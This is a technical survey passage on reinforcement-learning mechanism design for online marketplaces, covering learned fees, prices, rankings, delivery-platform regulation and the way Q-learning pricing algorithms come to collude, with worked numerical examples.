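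Yang and colleagues show why this can be necessary with a small game called Escape Room. One version has five players. A player earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if two others pull a lever, which costs them 1 each. The designer can add up to 2 to a player's reward for any action. The designer does best by paying two players slightly more than 1 each to pull the lever. The other three then leave and earn 30 between them, and subtracting 2 for the effort and about 2 for the payments gives a total of about 26.

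The meta-gradient designer found this plan. A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning alongside the players, as in the AI Economist, succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed that had been used to tune its settings. It usually failed because a payment for pulling the lever changes nothing in the episode in which the designer offers it. The players learn from the payment only afterwards, so the reward from that episode contains no information about whether the payment was a good idea.

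The difference was smaller in a version of the AI Economist's economy, where workers earn something at almost any tax rate and the planner always gets some feedback. The meta-gradient planner still reached higher welfare than joint training, without a curriculum. When Yang and colleagues added a curriculum to joint training, it ended no better than a fixed schedule modelled on US federal taxes, unlike in the original study. This is weak evidence against joint training in general, because the team had only four runs per method, used a smaller map and much shorter episodes, and rebuilt joint training from its published description. But it does suggest that the curriculum is hard to tune.

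Ideally, the designer would let participants finish learning before each update. Yang and colleagues judged this too demanding and looked only one learning step ahead. In the fee example, suppose the seller learns from its profits instead of reacting to the fee directly, and each learning step closes a fifth of the gap between its current price and its best one. Raising the fee by a small amount d then raises the next price by only 0.1d, although it will eventually raise it by 0.5d. A platform that looks one step ahead therefore counts only a fifth of the harm that a higher fee does to its sales. If both sides keep adjusting, the fee settles at 1/(1 + s), where s is the share of the gap that closes within the steps the platform looks ahead.

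| How far ahead the platform looks | Share of the gap closed | Fee it settles on | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| One learning step | 20% | 0.83 | 0.069 |
| Ten learning steps | 89% | 0.53 | 0.125 |
| Until the seller has fully adjusted | 100% | 0.50 | 0.125 |

Revenue here is nearly as high with ten steps as with full adjustment, but with one step it falls by almost half. The loss would be smaller if the seller learned faster or could see the fee and react to it.

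The planner was similarly short-sighted in one of Yang and colleagues' own runs. After about 1,300 episodes, it had raised welfare sharply by taxing skilled workers until incomes were nearly equal, but the workers had not yet responded by working less. When they did, productivity collapsed, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900, so a company that had stopped training at the early peak would have chosen a very bad rule. The planner then changed its rates, and productivity recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000.

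The method also requires access to each participant's network parameters and gradients, or an imitation of the participant trained on its behaviour. Each participant's reward must change smoothly with the rule. Taxes, tolls and fees meet this condition, but a rule that either shows or hides a seller does not, unless the designer makes the choice probabilistic. Sellers that use Q-learning add a further difficulty because they always switch abruptly from one price to another.

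### Waiting for the whole response

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a method called the Stackelberg POMDP for the display market and the other simulations described earlier. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the program can observe only part of the situation. In the Stackelberg POMDP, each of the platform's training episodes includes the participants' entire learning process.

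An episode has two phases. In the response phase, the participants learn from scratch how to act under the current rule, and the platform receives no reward. In the reward phase, the participants stop learning, a new market opens, and the platform receives rewards while they act as they have learned to.

```
repeat until training ends:
    reset the participants' response procedure

    # Response phase: the platform's reward is always zero
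    for e = 1 to E:
        h = situation for which the procedure needs the platform's action
        a = action drawn from rule(h)
        use a to update the participants' behaviour
    freeze the participants' behaviour

    # Reward phase
    open a new market
    for t = 1 to T:
        h = everything the platform has observed in this market
        a = action drawn from rule(h)
        let the participants act, and add the platform's reward to the total

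    update the rule, crediting the total to the actions in both phases
```

The response procedure can be Q-learning, no-regret learning or any other method that learns about the rule only by looking up what the platform would do in particular situations. It does not need to reach an equilibrium.

This gives the platform a fixed learning problem. The participants still change within each episode, but they restart from the same point in the next one, so their behavior depends only on the current rule and chance. In joint training, by contrast, their behavior also depends on what they learned under earlier rules.

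Gerstgrasser and colleagues train the rule with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how much a policy changes in each update. They add a second network, called a critic, that predicts the total reward. The critic receives information about how far the participants' learning has progressed, which makes its predictions more accurate, but the rule uses only information that a real platform would have.

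Their main theorem is that every rule the platform could commit to corresponds to a policy in this decision problem with the same expected reward, and vice versa, so the best policy corresponds to the best rule. The proof follows the two phases. The response phase runs the response procedure exactly as it would outside the training program, so each pattern of participant behaviour occurs with the same probability. The reward phase is an ordinary run of the market against that behaviour. Since the response phase adds no reward, the expected totals are equal.

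The theorem requires the platform to act the same way in both phases whenever it faces the same situation. Its policy may use everything it has observed in the current market, but not the phase or the earlier lookups. Otherwise, the platform in the fee example could charge nothing until the seller settled on a price of 1/2, and then charge a fee of 1. It would collect 0.5 per potential buyer, the same impossible revenue that the designer predicted from old sales records, because the seller would have set its price in response to a fee of zero.

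### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the best rule and does not guarantee that training will find it. Rawat points out that reinforcement learning has no global guarantee of convergence outside methods that keep a separate table entry for each situation. PPO with neural networks is not one of those methods, so it lacks this guarantee.

The best rule also depends on the response procedure that the designer assumes. Suppose the simulated seller in the fee example starts every episode at a price of 1/2 and stops learning after closing 80% of the gap to its best price. The best fee against this seller is 0.625, with predicted revenue of 0.156. Against a seller who adjusts fully, that fee earns 0.117, slightly less than the true maximum of 0.125. If the simulated seller closes just half the gap, the best fee is 1 and the predicted revenue is 0.25, but the platform would earn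 nothing from a seller who adjusts fully.

Measuring deviation gains detects the worse of these errors. At a fee of 1, the half-adjusted seller could gain 0.0625 per potential buyer by changing its price, which is above the limit of 0.05 that Gerstgrasser and colleagues set in their market with buyer messages. The seller who closed 80% of the gap could gain only 0.004 and would pass. For Q-learning sellers, Gerstgrasser and colleagues require only stable behaviour, so the result depends more on whether real sellers learn as the simulated ones do.

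### Crediting actions in the response phase

Although the response phase earns no reward, updating the rule using only the actions from the reward phase can go wrong, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed with a small game. In market terms, suppose a platform decides whether to offer a service that costs it 1. A seller who joins the platform brings it 2. The seller does best by joining if the platform offers the service and by staying away if not.

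The platform offers the service with probability p. The seller checks once and joins if it sees the service. Let X be 1 if the seller joins and 0 otherwise. The platform then chooses independently, again with probability p, whether to offer the service. Let A be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The platform's reward is 2X − A, which averages 2p − p = p, so it should always offer the service.

The basic learning method here is REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Each action contributes the total reward multiplied by the difference between the action and its average:

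- The action in the reward phase contributes (2X − A)(A − p), which averages −p(1 − p).
- The action in the response phase contributes (2X − A)(X − p), which averages 2p(1 − p).

Together they give p(1 − p), which correctly increases p. The reward-phase action alone gives −p(1 − p), which reduces p at the same rate, because it includes the cost of the service but omits the sellers the service attracts.

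In the experiment, the platform started at p = 1/2 and made 1,000 updates, each based on 64 episodes. Across 25 runs, the final value of p averaged 0.989 when the platform credited both actions and 0.011 when it credited only the second.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues designed this game so that the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and the indirect one is larger, so leaving out the response phase reverses the update. That is not always the case. In the fee example, the direct effect of a higher fee outweighs the indirect one until the fee reaches 1/2. A platform that ignored the response would move in the right direction until then, and so appear to be learning well, before moving in the wrong direction.

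### Rewards earned while participants learn

A second experiment tested what happens if the platform does earn rewards in the response phase. The platform and one participant each choose A or B. If both choose A, the platform gets 2 and the participant 0.001. If both choose B, the platform gets 1 and the participant 2. If they choose differently, the participant gets nothing and the platform gets either 0 or −5, depending on the version of the game.

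A platform that commits to A should get a reward of 2, because A is the participant's best reply by a small margin. But the participant is slow to learn this because its reward is only 0.001. It had ten rounds of Q-learning before the final round, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues judged the result by the final round alone.

| Rewards that the platform was trained on | Runs that reached 2, no penalty for differing | Runs that reached 2, penalty of 5 |
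|---|---|---|
| Final round only | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Learning rounds and final round | 5 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The other runs settled on B, which gives the platform a lower payoff but which the participant has good reason to learn. This was often a sensible choice for the objective those platforms had, which differed from the one on which they were judged. If the participant would learn B immediately, committing to A is better over all eleven rounds only if the participant takes at most five rounds to learn it, or at most one if there is a penalty.

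Sometimes the rule should be chosen for how well it does while participants are still learning. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trains rules to do well over the participants' whole learning path. In an inner loop, participants improve their behaviour step by step under a fixed rule, and the program adds up the rule's reward at every step. An outer loop then adjusts the rule to increase this total. In one test, four participants each pay part of their money into a shared pool, which grows by 60%. The rule decides how to divide the pool, with the aim of making the participants as well off as possible on average. When people played the game, they had ten rounds and received a bonus based on their total earnings. They were learning throughout the experiment, so all their earnings depended on how well the rule worked during learning.

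A marketplace is usually between these two cases. Sellers and buyers gain or lose real money while they adjust to a new rule, but the rule may stay in force long after that. Suppose the participant in the game with the penalty needed all ten rounds to learn A. The platform would lose 50 over those rounds, whereas it could have earned 10 from B. A then earns 1 more per round than B, so the platform would need 60 further rounds to make up the difference. A platform should choose A if it expects to keep its rule for much longer than that, and B if it revises its rules often.

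If these rewards are counted, the speed of simulated learning also matters. When sellers react as soon as they hear of a new rule, a designer who counts every round of Q-learning gives far too much weight to an adjustment period that hardly exists. If the simulated participants learn at an unrealistic speed, it is safer to judge the rule by their final behavior and estimate the losses during the transition separately.

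### Computing cost and pretrained participants

Every method that waits for participants to respond needs extra computation to simulate their responses. A version by Balaguer and colleagues that needs no access to the participants' inner workings tries 256 slightly different rules for each update, runs the participants' learning under each, and moves towards the rules with the highest totals. With 50 learning steps per run and 10,000 updates, that makes 128 million evaluations of the game. This is feasible for the two-player, two-action games they tested, because a short formula gives the result of each evaluation, but a large simulated marketplace could require too much computation.

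Storing the platform's decisions saves computation. If the rule is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation, the program needs to evaluate its network only once per situation. In the display market, the order of the two sellers does not matter, so 15 possible prices make 120 different pairs, and the platform makes at most 120 decisions per episode, though the sellers may play for millions of rounds. The platform can still explore by picking an action at random the first time a situation comes up and repeating it for the rest of the episode. However, storage does not shorten the sellers' own learning, and deterministic rules can be worse than random ones. In Garrido-Merchán's small game, the leader earned 3.5 by committing to choose at random.

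Pretrained participants, such as the network that trades ammunition in the Space Invaders market, save much more training. Gerstgrasser and colleagues freeze this network before they train the leader. Each training episode begins with five lookups of the leader's prices, one for each trade. If the buyer leads, these are the highest prices it will pay. The frozen network receives the five prices, and a game of 205 steps follows. Training one leader took about 9,500 episodes, or two million steps. Training a new participant for each episode would have required about 19 billion steps, assuming each participant took two million, as the final stage of the network's training did. Training all 50 leaders took about 300 hours of running time in total, with five processor cores per leader.

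The frozen participant becomes the response procedure, so the theorem still applies, but the best rule is now the best one against this particular network, including its mistakes. The team therefore tested the networks before training any leaders. The buyer bought all five units at prices up to 0.5, fewer at higher prices and none at a price of 1. The seller kept its ammunition when the buyer would pay no more than 0.1, and sold all of it when the buyer would pay 0.2 or more. These tests show that the networks respond in the right direction, but not that they respond as profitably as they could. Because all the leaders faced the same trained buyer or the same trained seller, the differences between runs don't show how much the results would change if the designer retrained the participants.

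In a marketplace with many sellers, each seller's best response also depends on what the others do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe a related approach by Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), who pretrain networks to approximate the equilibrium among several participants and then improve the incentives by differentiating through those networks. The approach handles participants who respond to one another, but only in games where they all act once and simultaneously.

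## Learned prices, fees and allocations

A rule is easiest to learn when participants have an obvious best move under every version of it, because the simulator can then calculate what they will do without a response procedure. This is true of offers made to one buyer at a time, but not of advertising prices, rankings or platform fees. Researchers who used simulations to learn these other rules had to decide how far ahead participants would look, and some of their simulated participants hardly look ahead at all.

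### Offers to one buyer at a time

In a sequential price mechanism, a platform visits buyers one at a time and quotes each a price for every unsold item. The buyer buys whatever they want at those prices, and the platform does not return to them. Brero, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms*, trained a program to choose the prices and the order of the visits.

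Prices may have to differ between buyers for an item to go to whoever values it most. Suppose a platform offers one item to two buyers in turn, each of whom values it at 1 or 3 with equal probability. If the platform charges both buyers 0, the first always takes the item, which is worth 2 to them on average. If it charges both 2, only a buyer with a value of 3 accepts, so the item stays unsold a quarter of the time and the average value is 2.25. If it charges the first buyer 2 and the second 0, the item always goes to whoever values it most, and the average rises to 2.5.

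With two identical items and three such buyers, the best price also depends on whether earlier buyers bought. The platform should ask the first buyer for 2. If that buyer refuses, two items remain for two buyers, so the platform should give them away. If the first buyer accepts, one item remains for two buyers, so the platform should ask the second buyer for 2 and, if that buyer refuses, give the item to the last. The average total value is then 4.75, compared with 4.5 for the best prices fixed in advance.

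At each step, Brero and colleagues' program is given the remaining buyers and items. Some versions are also given who has bought what, and at which prices. The program then selects the next buyer and sets the prices. It receives a reward only at the end of the sale, which can be welfare (here, the total value of the items to the people who get them), revenue, or the value received by the worst-off buyer.

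This goal determines what the program has to remember. When buyers' values are unrelated, Brero and colleagues prove that knowing the remaining buyers and items is enough to maximise welfare or revenue, but helping the worst-off buyer can also require knowing how much earlier buyers got. Suppose the platform can continue the sale cautiously, leaving the worst-off remaining buyer with 5 or 1, or take a risk that leaves that buyer with 10 or 0, with equal probabilities in both cases. If an earlier buyer got only 2, caution is better, because the worst-off buyer overall then gets 1.5 on average instead of 1. If every earlier buyer got at least 10, the risk is better, with an average of 5 instead of 3.

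Memory also helps when buyers' values are correlated, because one buyer's refusal suggests that the others may value the item less too. Brero and colleagues tested this with 20 buyers and five identical items. A program that saw past prices and purchases produced substantially more welfare than the best fixed prices, and than giving the items away to buyers in random order. The program also found the best rule in five smaller markets where theory predicts its form. The published learning curves cover only the best three of six training runs, so they don't show how often training fails.

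The simulated buyers are fully rational, but they cannot gain by acting strategically within a single sale. Each gets only one visit, so refusing a good offer cannot bring a better one. The simulator does not model repeated sales, where a buyer might refuse a fair price today in the hope of a lower one later. A real platform would also have to estimate buyers' values from past behaviour. In the conference version of *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms*, Brero, Eden and colleagues (2021) warn that such data may not reflect people's true preferences, partly because people behave strategically.

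### Letting buyers send a message first

In a sequential price mechanism, the platform makes its first offer knowing only the distribution of buyers' values. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added a round of messages before that offer. Each buyer knows their own value and sends one of two labels. The platform sees both buyers' labels before choosing the order and prices of its offers.

In their main example, the platform has one item and two buyers. Buyer 1 values it at 0.2 with probability 80% and at 1 otherwise. Buyer 2 values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. Without messages, the platform does best by offering the item to buyer 2 for 0.2 and, if buyer 2 refuses, giving it to buyer 1. This misallocates the item only when the values are 1 and 0.4, because buyer 2 then takes an item that buyer 1 values more. Starting with buyer 1 is worse, with welfare of at most 0.36.

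Now let each buyer report "low" or "high". The platform proceeds as follows:

- If buyer 2 reports low, it offers the item to buyer 1 for nothing.
- If buyer 2 reports high and buyer 1 low, it offers the item to buyer 2 for 0.2.
- If both report high, it offers the item to buyer 1 for 0.4.
- After any refusal, it offers the item to the other buyer for nothing.

If both buyers report honestly, the item always goes to whoever values it most.

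| Buyer 1's value | Buyer 2's value | Probability | Welfare without messages | Welfare with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.4 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.380 | 0.440 |

The buyers have no reason to lie. If buyer 1 has a value of 1 and reports high, they get the item for nothing half the time and for 0.4 the other half, an average gain of 0.80. If they report low, they pay nothing but lose the item whenever buyer 2 reports high, so their average gain falls to 0.50. The same calculation for the other cases gives the following payoffs.

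| Buyer and value | Payoff from the honest label | Payoff from the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1, value 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Buyer 1, value 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Buyer 2, value 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer 2, value 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

This depends on the prices. If the platform asked buyer 1 for only 0.1 when both report high, a buyer 1 who values the item at 0.2 would gain 0.15 by reporting high but only 0.10 by reporting low. They would therefore lie, and sometimes take the item from a buyer who values it twice as much.

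The simulated buyers used multiplicative weights, the no-regret method described earlier, to learn which label to send under each candidate rule. They had no information about what the labels meant and no instruction to be honest. The program learned the rule from the resulting welfare, and all 25 training runs ended at 0.440.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then made the problem harder by giving each buyer three to six equally likely values, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, while keeping only two labels. The learned welfare in the table is averaged over 25 runs, using the best rule each run found at any of its regular checks. The last column counts only each run's final rule.

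| Possible values per buyer | Highest possible welfare | Best without messages | Learned with messages | Final rules that were fully efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4400 | 0.3800 | 0.4400 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.7222 | 0.6667 | 0.7222 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.7083 | 0.6667 | 0.7058 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7000 | 0.6500 | 0.6896 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.6944 | 0.6500 | 0.6838 | 0% |

Messages helped in every case, but training became less reliable as the number of values grew. With five values, a fifth of the runs found a fully efficient rule and then lost it. With six values, no run found one, though the learned rules closed about three-quarters of the gap between the best rule without messages and full efficiency.

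These buyers respond to the rule, since they would learn to mislead the platform under a badly designed one. However, the limit of 0.05 on what they can gain by deviating is fairly loose, because messages raise welfare by only 0.034 to 0.060. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that the buyers' behaviour often met stricter conditions, but they tested only two buyers and one item.

### Reserve prices in search advertising

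A search engine auctions the advertising slots beside its results. The highest bidder gets the top slot, and an advertiser whose ad is clicked pays an amount based on the next bid down, or the reserve price set for that advertiser if it is higher. Reserve prices therefore matter most when few advertisers compete, so Shen and colleagues chose 400 Baidu keywords that each got at least 80% of their revenue from three or fewer advertisers. Together, these keywords brought in about a tenth of Baidu's revenue.

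Each day, the program receives the distribution of each major advertiser's recent bids over 100 price ranges. It can keep an advertiser's reserve price the same, raise it by 5% or cut it by 5%. The reward is revenue, with later days counting for less, and the program searches five steps ahead. Rawat notes that exact formulas for how rational bidders should bid exist only for a narrow range of auctions. Shen and colleagues instead predicted bids with their forecasting networks, one per advertiser, using the last four days of bids, ad views, clicks and payments as inputs.

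One of the fixed schemes in the comparison sets the reserve price that would earn most if advertisers kept bidding as before, which is the same mistake the designer made in the fee example. In the simulation, revenue rose sharply on the first day, fell steeply and settled within two weeks. When Baidu had earlier tried such prices on real advertisers, revenue also dropped back after 10 to 20 days, but it remained about 10% higher than before. Real advertisers therefore respond to reserve prices, but not enough to eliminate the gain. The similarity between the two results also supports the forecasts, though only for this kind of change.

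Over 120 simulated days, a much simpler rule earned almost as much as the learned one. The simple rule cuts one randomly chosen advertiser's reserve price by 5%, keeps the cut if revenue rises, and otherwise raises the price by 5%. The learned rule earned several percent less when it changed prices weekly instead of daily, and about as much as the simple rule when it changed them every three days.

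Shen and colleagues suggest that the simple rule's success may mean that advertisers are not very strategic. But they tested it on simulated advertisers, so the result mainly reflects how the forecasting networks behave. These networks have no goals and continue patterns recorded when reserve prices were low, using only the previous four days of data. They could not represent an advertiser who bids low for a month so that the program will lower their reserve price, so this kind of manipulation needs separate tests.

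### Dividing buyers' attention among sellers

A ranking divides attention among sellers. Suppose the top, middle and bottom places on a page get 50%, 30% and 20% of the clicks. If two sellers take turns in the top and middle places while a third stays at the bottom, the first two get 40% each and the third 20%. A platform can therefore choose the shares first and then find a rotation that produces them. Cai and colleagues use this to replace the enormous number of possible rankings with one number per seller, its share of attention. They allow a seller to appear in several places on one page, which makes larger shares possible.

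The state, actions and reward are those described earlier, with only the previous round's records in the state. Buyers have the same demand as in the fee example. Each seller has a private cost and learns its price in one of four ways:

- It usually charges the price that has earned most so far, but tries a random one about 10% of the time.
- It charges random prices for the first 20 of 200 rounds and then sticks to the best.
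- It favours prices with high average profits, with a bonus for prices it has rarely tried (a method called UCB1).
- It gradually shifts probability towards profitable prices, without assuming that the market is stable (Exp3).

A general-purpose learning program failed to converge with 200 sellers, so Cai and colleagues built one that scores each seller separately, using that seller's record and a summary of the whole market, and turns the scores into shares of attention. This program earned more revenue than the general-purpose one and two simpler rules, whether the sellers all used the same one of four learning methods or a quarter of them used each. This held whether sellers' costs stayed fixed or changed every round. The program also did best with 10,000 sellers whose costs stayed fixed, after the researchers split them into 50 groups of 200 and divided the attention equally among the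 groups.

A simple greedy rule gives each seller attention in proportion to its revenue in the previous round. Suppose two sellers start with equal attention and have costs of 0 and 0.4. Their most profitable prices in a single round are 0.5 and 0.7, which bring in revenue of 0.25 and 0.21 per unit of attention. The difference compounds, and after ten rounds the low-cost seller has 85% of the attention. The high-cost seller then earns a profit of 0.013 a round. If it had charged 0.5 from the start, it would have kept half the attention and would be earning 0.025. A seller who looks ahead would therefore cut its price, and a good ranking rule has to be designed with this response in mind.

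Cai and colleagues' sellers can barely learn to do so. They credit each round's profit to the price they charged in that round, although the attention they received depended on the previous price, so they adapt to the ranking without planning around it. They can learn the delayed effect if they hold a price for several rounds, but not while choosing prices at random. The learning program also assumes that sellers do not react to one another's records, which is true of these simulated sellers but would be false in a market where sellers undercut their rivals.

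In *Speeding up the Metabolism in E-commerce by Reinforcement Mechanism Design*, He, Pan and colleagues (2018) aimed to help new products on a site run by Alibaba. New products get little attention when a site ranks by past clicks, because they have not had time to collect any. In the paper's simulator, products pass through introduction, growth, maturity and decline. A growing product's click rate rises towards 10–15% as more people see it. If enough people see it in time, it matures and keeps its high click rate for a while. Otherwise it goes straight into decline, where its click rate falls towards 1–5%.

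The program sees a sample of 1,000 products and sets one weight for each of 15 product attributes. A formula turns the weighted attributes into a score between 0 and 1 for every product, and each product gets attention in proportion to e raised to its score. The reward is each product's clicks divided by its age, averaged across products. Compared with giving attention in proportion to click rates, the learned rule raised the reward by 30% and total clicks by 6%, and products matured 26% sooner. Total clicks are the better measure of how much shoppers benefited, because the reward gives more weight to clicks on newer products.

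Some of this improvement may not come from learning. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the formula never gives one product more than about 2.7 times as much attention as another. Under the click-rate rule used for comparison, the ratio can reach 15, since click rates range from 1% to 15%. The learned rule therefore spreads attention more evenly whatever weights it uses, which helps new products. A comparison with an equal division of attention would have separated this effect from that of learning, but He and colleagues compared their method only with the click-rate rule and with simpler versions of their own program.

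The products in this simulator follow a fixed life cycle, and no sellers make decisions about them. On a real site that favoured new products, sellers could relist old stock as new to get the extra attention. Because the simulator has no such sellers, it never penalised the program for a rule that encourages relisting.

### Fees and recommendations in a crisis

During the pandemic, some delivery platforms charged restaurants commissions of up to 30% per order, and several US states and cities responded with caps. Wang and colleagues report that the day after Jersey City capped fees at 10%, Uber Eats added a $3 delivery fee for customers and reduced the area in which restaurants could deliver. They study what a regulator can achieve against a platform that adjusts in this way. In the simulated lockdown described earlier, the platform uses reinforcement learning to set fees and recommendations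 to maximise its own revenue.

A small example in the study shows why recommendations matter as much as fees. In one version, buyer 1 places two orders a month. The first is worth 1.9 to them if seller 1 fills it and 0.1 if seller 2 fills it. The second is worth 0.9 from seller 1 and 1.1 from seller 2. Buyer 2 places two orders worth 0.9 each from seller 2, and has no use for what seller 1 offers. Each seller earns 1 per sale and pays 1 a month to stay open. Buying without the platform costs the buyer an extra 1 per order because of the lockdown, and buyer 1 does not know that seller 1 exists.

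| | Sellers who stay open | Fee per buyer | Fee per seller | Platform revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 1 | | | | 0.1 |
| Platform always recommends the closest match | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Platform chooses its recommendations freely | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Welfare is again the total for buyers, sellers and the platform. If the platform must recommend the closest match among its subscribers, it earns most by charging a seller fee that only seller 2 can afford and sending that seller all four orders. If it can recommend any seller it likes, it sends both of buyer 1's orders to seller 1. Seller 1 is a slightly worse match for one of them, which lowers its value by 0.2, but the extra sale keeps seller 1 in business, and the other order is worth 1.8 more than it was with seller 2. After seller 1's fixed costs, welfare is 0.6 higher, and the platform can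 then charge buyers more.

In the full simulation, an unregulated platform helped people trade during the lockdown but also raised its fees. Some sellers closed, and welfare after the crisis was lower than before it. Wang and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Taxing some of the platform's income, or capping only some of its fees, achieved little. The platform raised other fees and passed the cost on to its users.
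- Capping all fees protected sellers somewhat better. But a regulator would have to know the right level for each cap, and the researchers tested this only with a platform that always recommended the closest match.
- Freezing all fees at the level the platform would choose without a crisis, while leaving its recommendations free, worked best. The platform learned to direct orders so that a wider range of sellers stayed, because this brought in more subscription fees over time. Welfare also held up better.

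The freeze works because the platform can then earn more only by keeping more people subscribed. In practice, a platform that expected a freeze would have a reason to raise its fees beforehand. The platform cannot do this in the experiment, which uses fees chosen without a crisis.

In this study the platform acts far more strategically than its users. Because sellers cannot raise their prices in response to a fee, the simulation probably overstates how many of them would close under a high fee and understates how much of the fee buyers would pay. The finding that a platform can get around a partial cap depends less on these assumptions, and Uber Eats did this in Jersey City.

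### When a platform competes with its own sellers

A platform can also earn money by copying products that sell well. In their study of platform entry, Seo and colleagues examine when it should do so, given that sellers will stop looking for new products if they expect the platform to copy every successful one.

To illustrate the conflict, suppose a seller can pay 1.1 to try out a new product that has a one in four chance of becoming a hit. A hit earns 1 a month for a year, and the platform takes 20% of that as commission. The platform promises not to copy a hit for a certain number of months. Once it copies the hit, it takes all the remaining profit.

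| Months before the platform copies a hit | Seller's expected gain from trying | Does the seller try? | Platform's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1 | No | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | No | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | Yes | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.7 | Yes | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.3 | Yes | 0.6 |

The platform does best by waiting six months before copying a hit, just long enough to make the trial worthwhile for the seller. If it copied hits at once, sellers would stop trying new products and there would be no further hits to copy. An analyst with records only from a time when the platform never copied anyone could miss this effect. The records would show hits that each brought in 2.4 in commission, and the analyst might calculate that copying them at once would bring in 12 each. The platform also has to be able to commit to this delay, because once a hit exists, copying it immediately is always more profitable, and a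 seller who expects the platform to break its promise will not try anything new.

When several sellers can learn from one another's discoveries, each may prefer to wait while a rival runs the experiment, so a delay long enough for one seller may be too short for a group. In this case, the sellers are reinforcement learning agents. Unlike the sellers in the attention and fee studies, they decide whether to invest now based on what the platform has committed to do later.

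## Learned display rules against colluding pricing algorithms

Sellers' pricing algorithms respond to one another as well as to the platform, and in simulations they learn to keep prices high. A platform that wants low prices for its buyers can counter this by choosing which sellers to display. Amazon already chooses which offers to promote in the "buy box" on its product pages.

### How pricing algorithms come to collude

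*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices. To see how learning programs would behave in such a market, Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning sellers compete under the logit demand described earlier, with 15 possible prices and a unit cost of 1. Each program's memory was limited to the previous round's prices.

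In this market each seller earns 0.223 per consumer at the competitive price of 1.473, and 0.337 at 1.925, the price that maximises their joint profit. Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the profit gain, the share of the difference between these two profits that the sellers capture. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. In their main setting it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.320 per consumer. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

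Economists define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes price cuts unprofitable. High prices alone don't prove it, because sellers that had failed to learn might also charge too much. To test for collusion, the researchers waited until both programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its own price in the next round. Both then raised their prices back to the earlier level, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

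Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, one of the prices the programs often settled on. A seller who cuts to 1.61, its best reply for one round, raises its profit in that round from 0.323 to 0.355. The rival then drops to about 1.54. If the first seller also does, each earns 0.250. The first round of punishment alone costs the first seller more than twice what it gained from the cut, and several more rounds of reduced profit follow.

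After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before returning to the old level, which a system simply drifting back to its resting point wouldn't do. Collusion also weakened when punishment could not work. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, so that later profits counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16%, most of which could come from rounding to the nearest available price. Programs with no memory of past prices gained only slightly more.

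More competitors weakened the collusion without ending it. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%.

It is less clear how soon this would happen in a real market. With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, although profits began to rise much earlier. Each program also learned a strategy specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with one it had not trained with and switched off exploration, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The study covers only Q-learning, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite evidence that language-model sellers can collude too, and that German petrol stations' adoption of pricing software was associated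 with higher margins.

### Showing only the cheapest seller

Competition authorities mostly pursue explicit agreements, which these pricing algorithms don't make. A platform can act more directly by making high prices unprofitable. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies hand-designed rules that reward a price cut with more exposure to buyers. The simpler of its two main rules, price-directed prominence, shows only the seller with the lowest price and breaks ties at random. The other, dynamic price-directed prominence, also shows one seller but bases the choice partly on past prices, so a low price today can help a seller keep its place later.

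The simple rule makes undercutting much more tempting. If both sellers charge 1.80, each appears half the time and earns 0.276 per round on average. A seller that cuts its price slightly appears every time and earns almost twice as much. Patient sellers can still resist undercutting if they expect retaliation. If the rival responds by charging no more than cost for two rounds, the undercutter gains less than 0.28 and then loses about 0.51, with later profits discounted at 0.95 per round. If both sellers stay at 1.80, buyers see one product at that price and consumer surplus is 0.293, less than the 0.327 they get from two sellers who collude openly at 1.925.

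Sellers can also share the market under this rule by taking turns being the cheapest. Johnson and colleagues found in their simulations that a platform may need rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally, because these stop the algorithms from taking turns winning demand and splitting the profits. In theory, such rules can help consumers a great deal even when sellers are infinitely patient and trying to collude.

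Brero and colleagues tested both rules in their 2022 study of colluding sellers. Both raised consumer surplus compared with no intervention, and the dynamic rule raised it more. However, both leave buyers with a single product, and in the logit model having less choice by itself lowers consumer surplus.

### Learning a price ceiling

Brero and colleagues looked for rules that keep both sellers on the page. Their threshold rules set a price ceiling and show every seller whose price is at or below it. The ceiling can be constant or depend on the prices the two sellers have just posted.

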